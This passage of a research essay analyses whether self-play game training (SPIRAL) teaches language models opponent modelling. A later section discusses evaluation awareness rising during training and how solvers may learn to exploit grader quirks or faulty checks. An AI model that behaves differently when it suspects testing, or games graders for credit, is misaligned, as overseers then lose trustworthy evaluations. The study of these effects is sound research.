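If language models learn to model an opponent by playing against rivals but not by solving generated tasks, the two groups might differ in what they can do after training. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one network plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a simple three-card form of poker. The researchers then tested the trained models on eight reasoning benchmarks and on games the models had not practised.

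Training on all three games raised the benchmark average of a 4-billion-parameter model from 34.0 to 44.5, and training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to 39.7. SPIRAL and SPADE can't be compared directly because they used different versions of the models, different games and partly different benchmarks.

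Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. They take this as a sign that it had learned to exploit one opponent, although some of the extra wins could reflect better play. If their explanation is right, the model that learned most about a particular opponent gained less in general reasoning.

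To find out what transferred, they used GPT-4.1, another language model, to look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

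These categories do not separate opponent modelling from other reasoning. In a poker example of pattern recognition, the model notes that its opponent held a king in both earlier rounds, suggests that the opponent has strong cards or often bluffs, and plans a bet to exploit this. The matching example from mathematics is that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three. Only the poker example is about another player, and its reasoning is partly mistaken, because past deals don't make strong cards more likely in the next one. In the expected-value example, the model holds the lowest card and decides whether to call a bet. It should fold against any opponent, since the lowest card can't win.

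The results on new games don't isolate opponent modelling either. A model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice against the models trained on the other two games. In Pig Dice, players mainly decide when to stop rolling, so the result probably comes more from judging odds than from reading an opponent. A better test is Truth and Deception, where one player tries to mislead the other. Before training, the model won 49.6% of these games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training only on negotiation raised this to 82.8%, but training only on noughts and crosses raised it almost as much, to 79.9%.

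Noughts and crosses has no hidden information and gives players no chance to lie, so most of this improvement doesn't seem to require practice at reading a deceptive opponent. The models could have become better at general reasoning, or just at following a game's rules and format. When the three specialists played each other at Truth and Deception, the negotiation specialist won most often, at 55.8% of the time compared with 48.7% for the noughts-and-crosses specialist. Negotiation may therefore have taught something extra, but the win rate doesn't show whether this was a better model of opponents.

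Experiments by Weis et al. and Garcia Segura et al. come closer to isolating opponent modeling, but they use only simple games, so they don't show whether the skill transfers.

### Reasoning about tests and graders

Language models may come to reason about whoever designed a task even without an adversarial generator. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run focused on capabilities. A model is evaluation-aware here when its reasoning shows that it thinks someone is testing it.

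Pretraining could supply the idea, since the text includes discussion of exams, benchmarks and tests of AI systems. It explains the increase less well, because pretraining had finished before the run began. Further training may have made the model more likely to use what it had learned, or to write it down. Longer reasoning could have a similar effect. As an illustration, if each stretch of reasoning had an independent 2% chance of mentioning a test, eleven stretches would have about a 20% chance of at least one mention, with no change in what the model believed. This would require the reasoning to become about eleven times as long.

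The tasks may also look artificial. A fictional company with six employees, or a database with one suspicious record, is easy to recognise as a test. A model that got better at reading its situation in general would notice such signs more often. It would be using knowledge of what tests look like, which it could have without knowing what a particular designer wanted.

Training may also reward the model for guessing how the grader works. Suppose an instruction has two reasonable readings, and an automatic grader accepts only one. A solver that can't tell which is right succeeds half the time. If it learns that graders of this type accept the more literal reading 80% of the time, it can raise its success rate to 80% by always choosing that reading. The grader's rule is then a hidden feature of the task, like the correct fruit in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, and reinforcement learning directly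 rewards the solver for learning how often each rule occurs.

SPADE's tool-use environments can create the same incentive by accident. Liu and colleagues instruct the proposer to avoid tasks in which the user asks for a visit "next week" while the program checks for a date on or after one particular day. The solver can't know that day, so it has to guess what the proposer had in mind. The proposer is also told to avoid checks that are already satisfied at the start, which let the solver skip a step and still get credit. Liu and colleagues automatically filter out faulty environments, but if any remained, a solver would benefit from knowing its proposer's typical mistakes. It could learn these mistakes from its rewards without representing the proposer's goal of creating regret.

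These explanations could all be partly right, and they lead to different kinds of knowledge. A model that infers it is probably being tested may have only a prior over tasks. If it also infers what the designer hopes to find, it has a goal model, but neither inference requires an adaptation model.

The increase from 2% to 20.6% therefore concerns task designers in general. It doesn't show that a regret-maximising generator makes a solver more likely to reason about who wrote the task, because the two figures come from different stages of a training run, not different kinds of generator. If the increase came from rewarding the solver for guessing what the grader would accept, a fixed set of ambiguous tasks could have the same effect, and an adversarial proposer that wrote clear tasks with reliable checks might weaken it.
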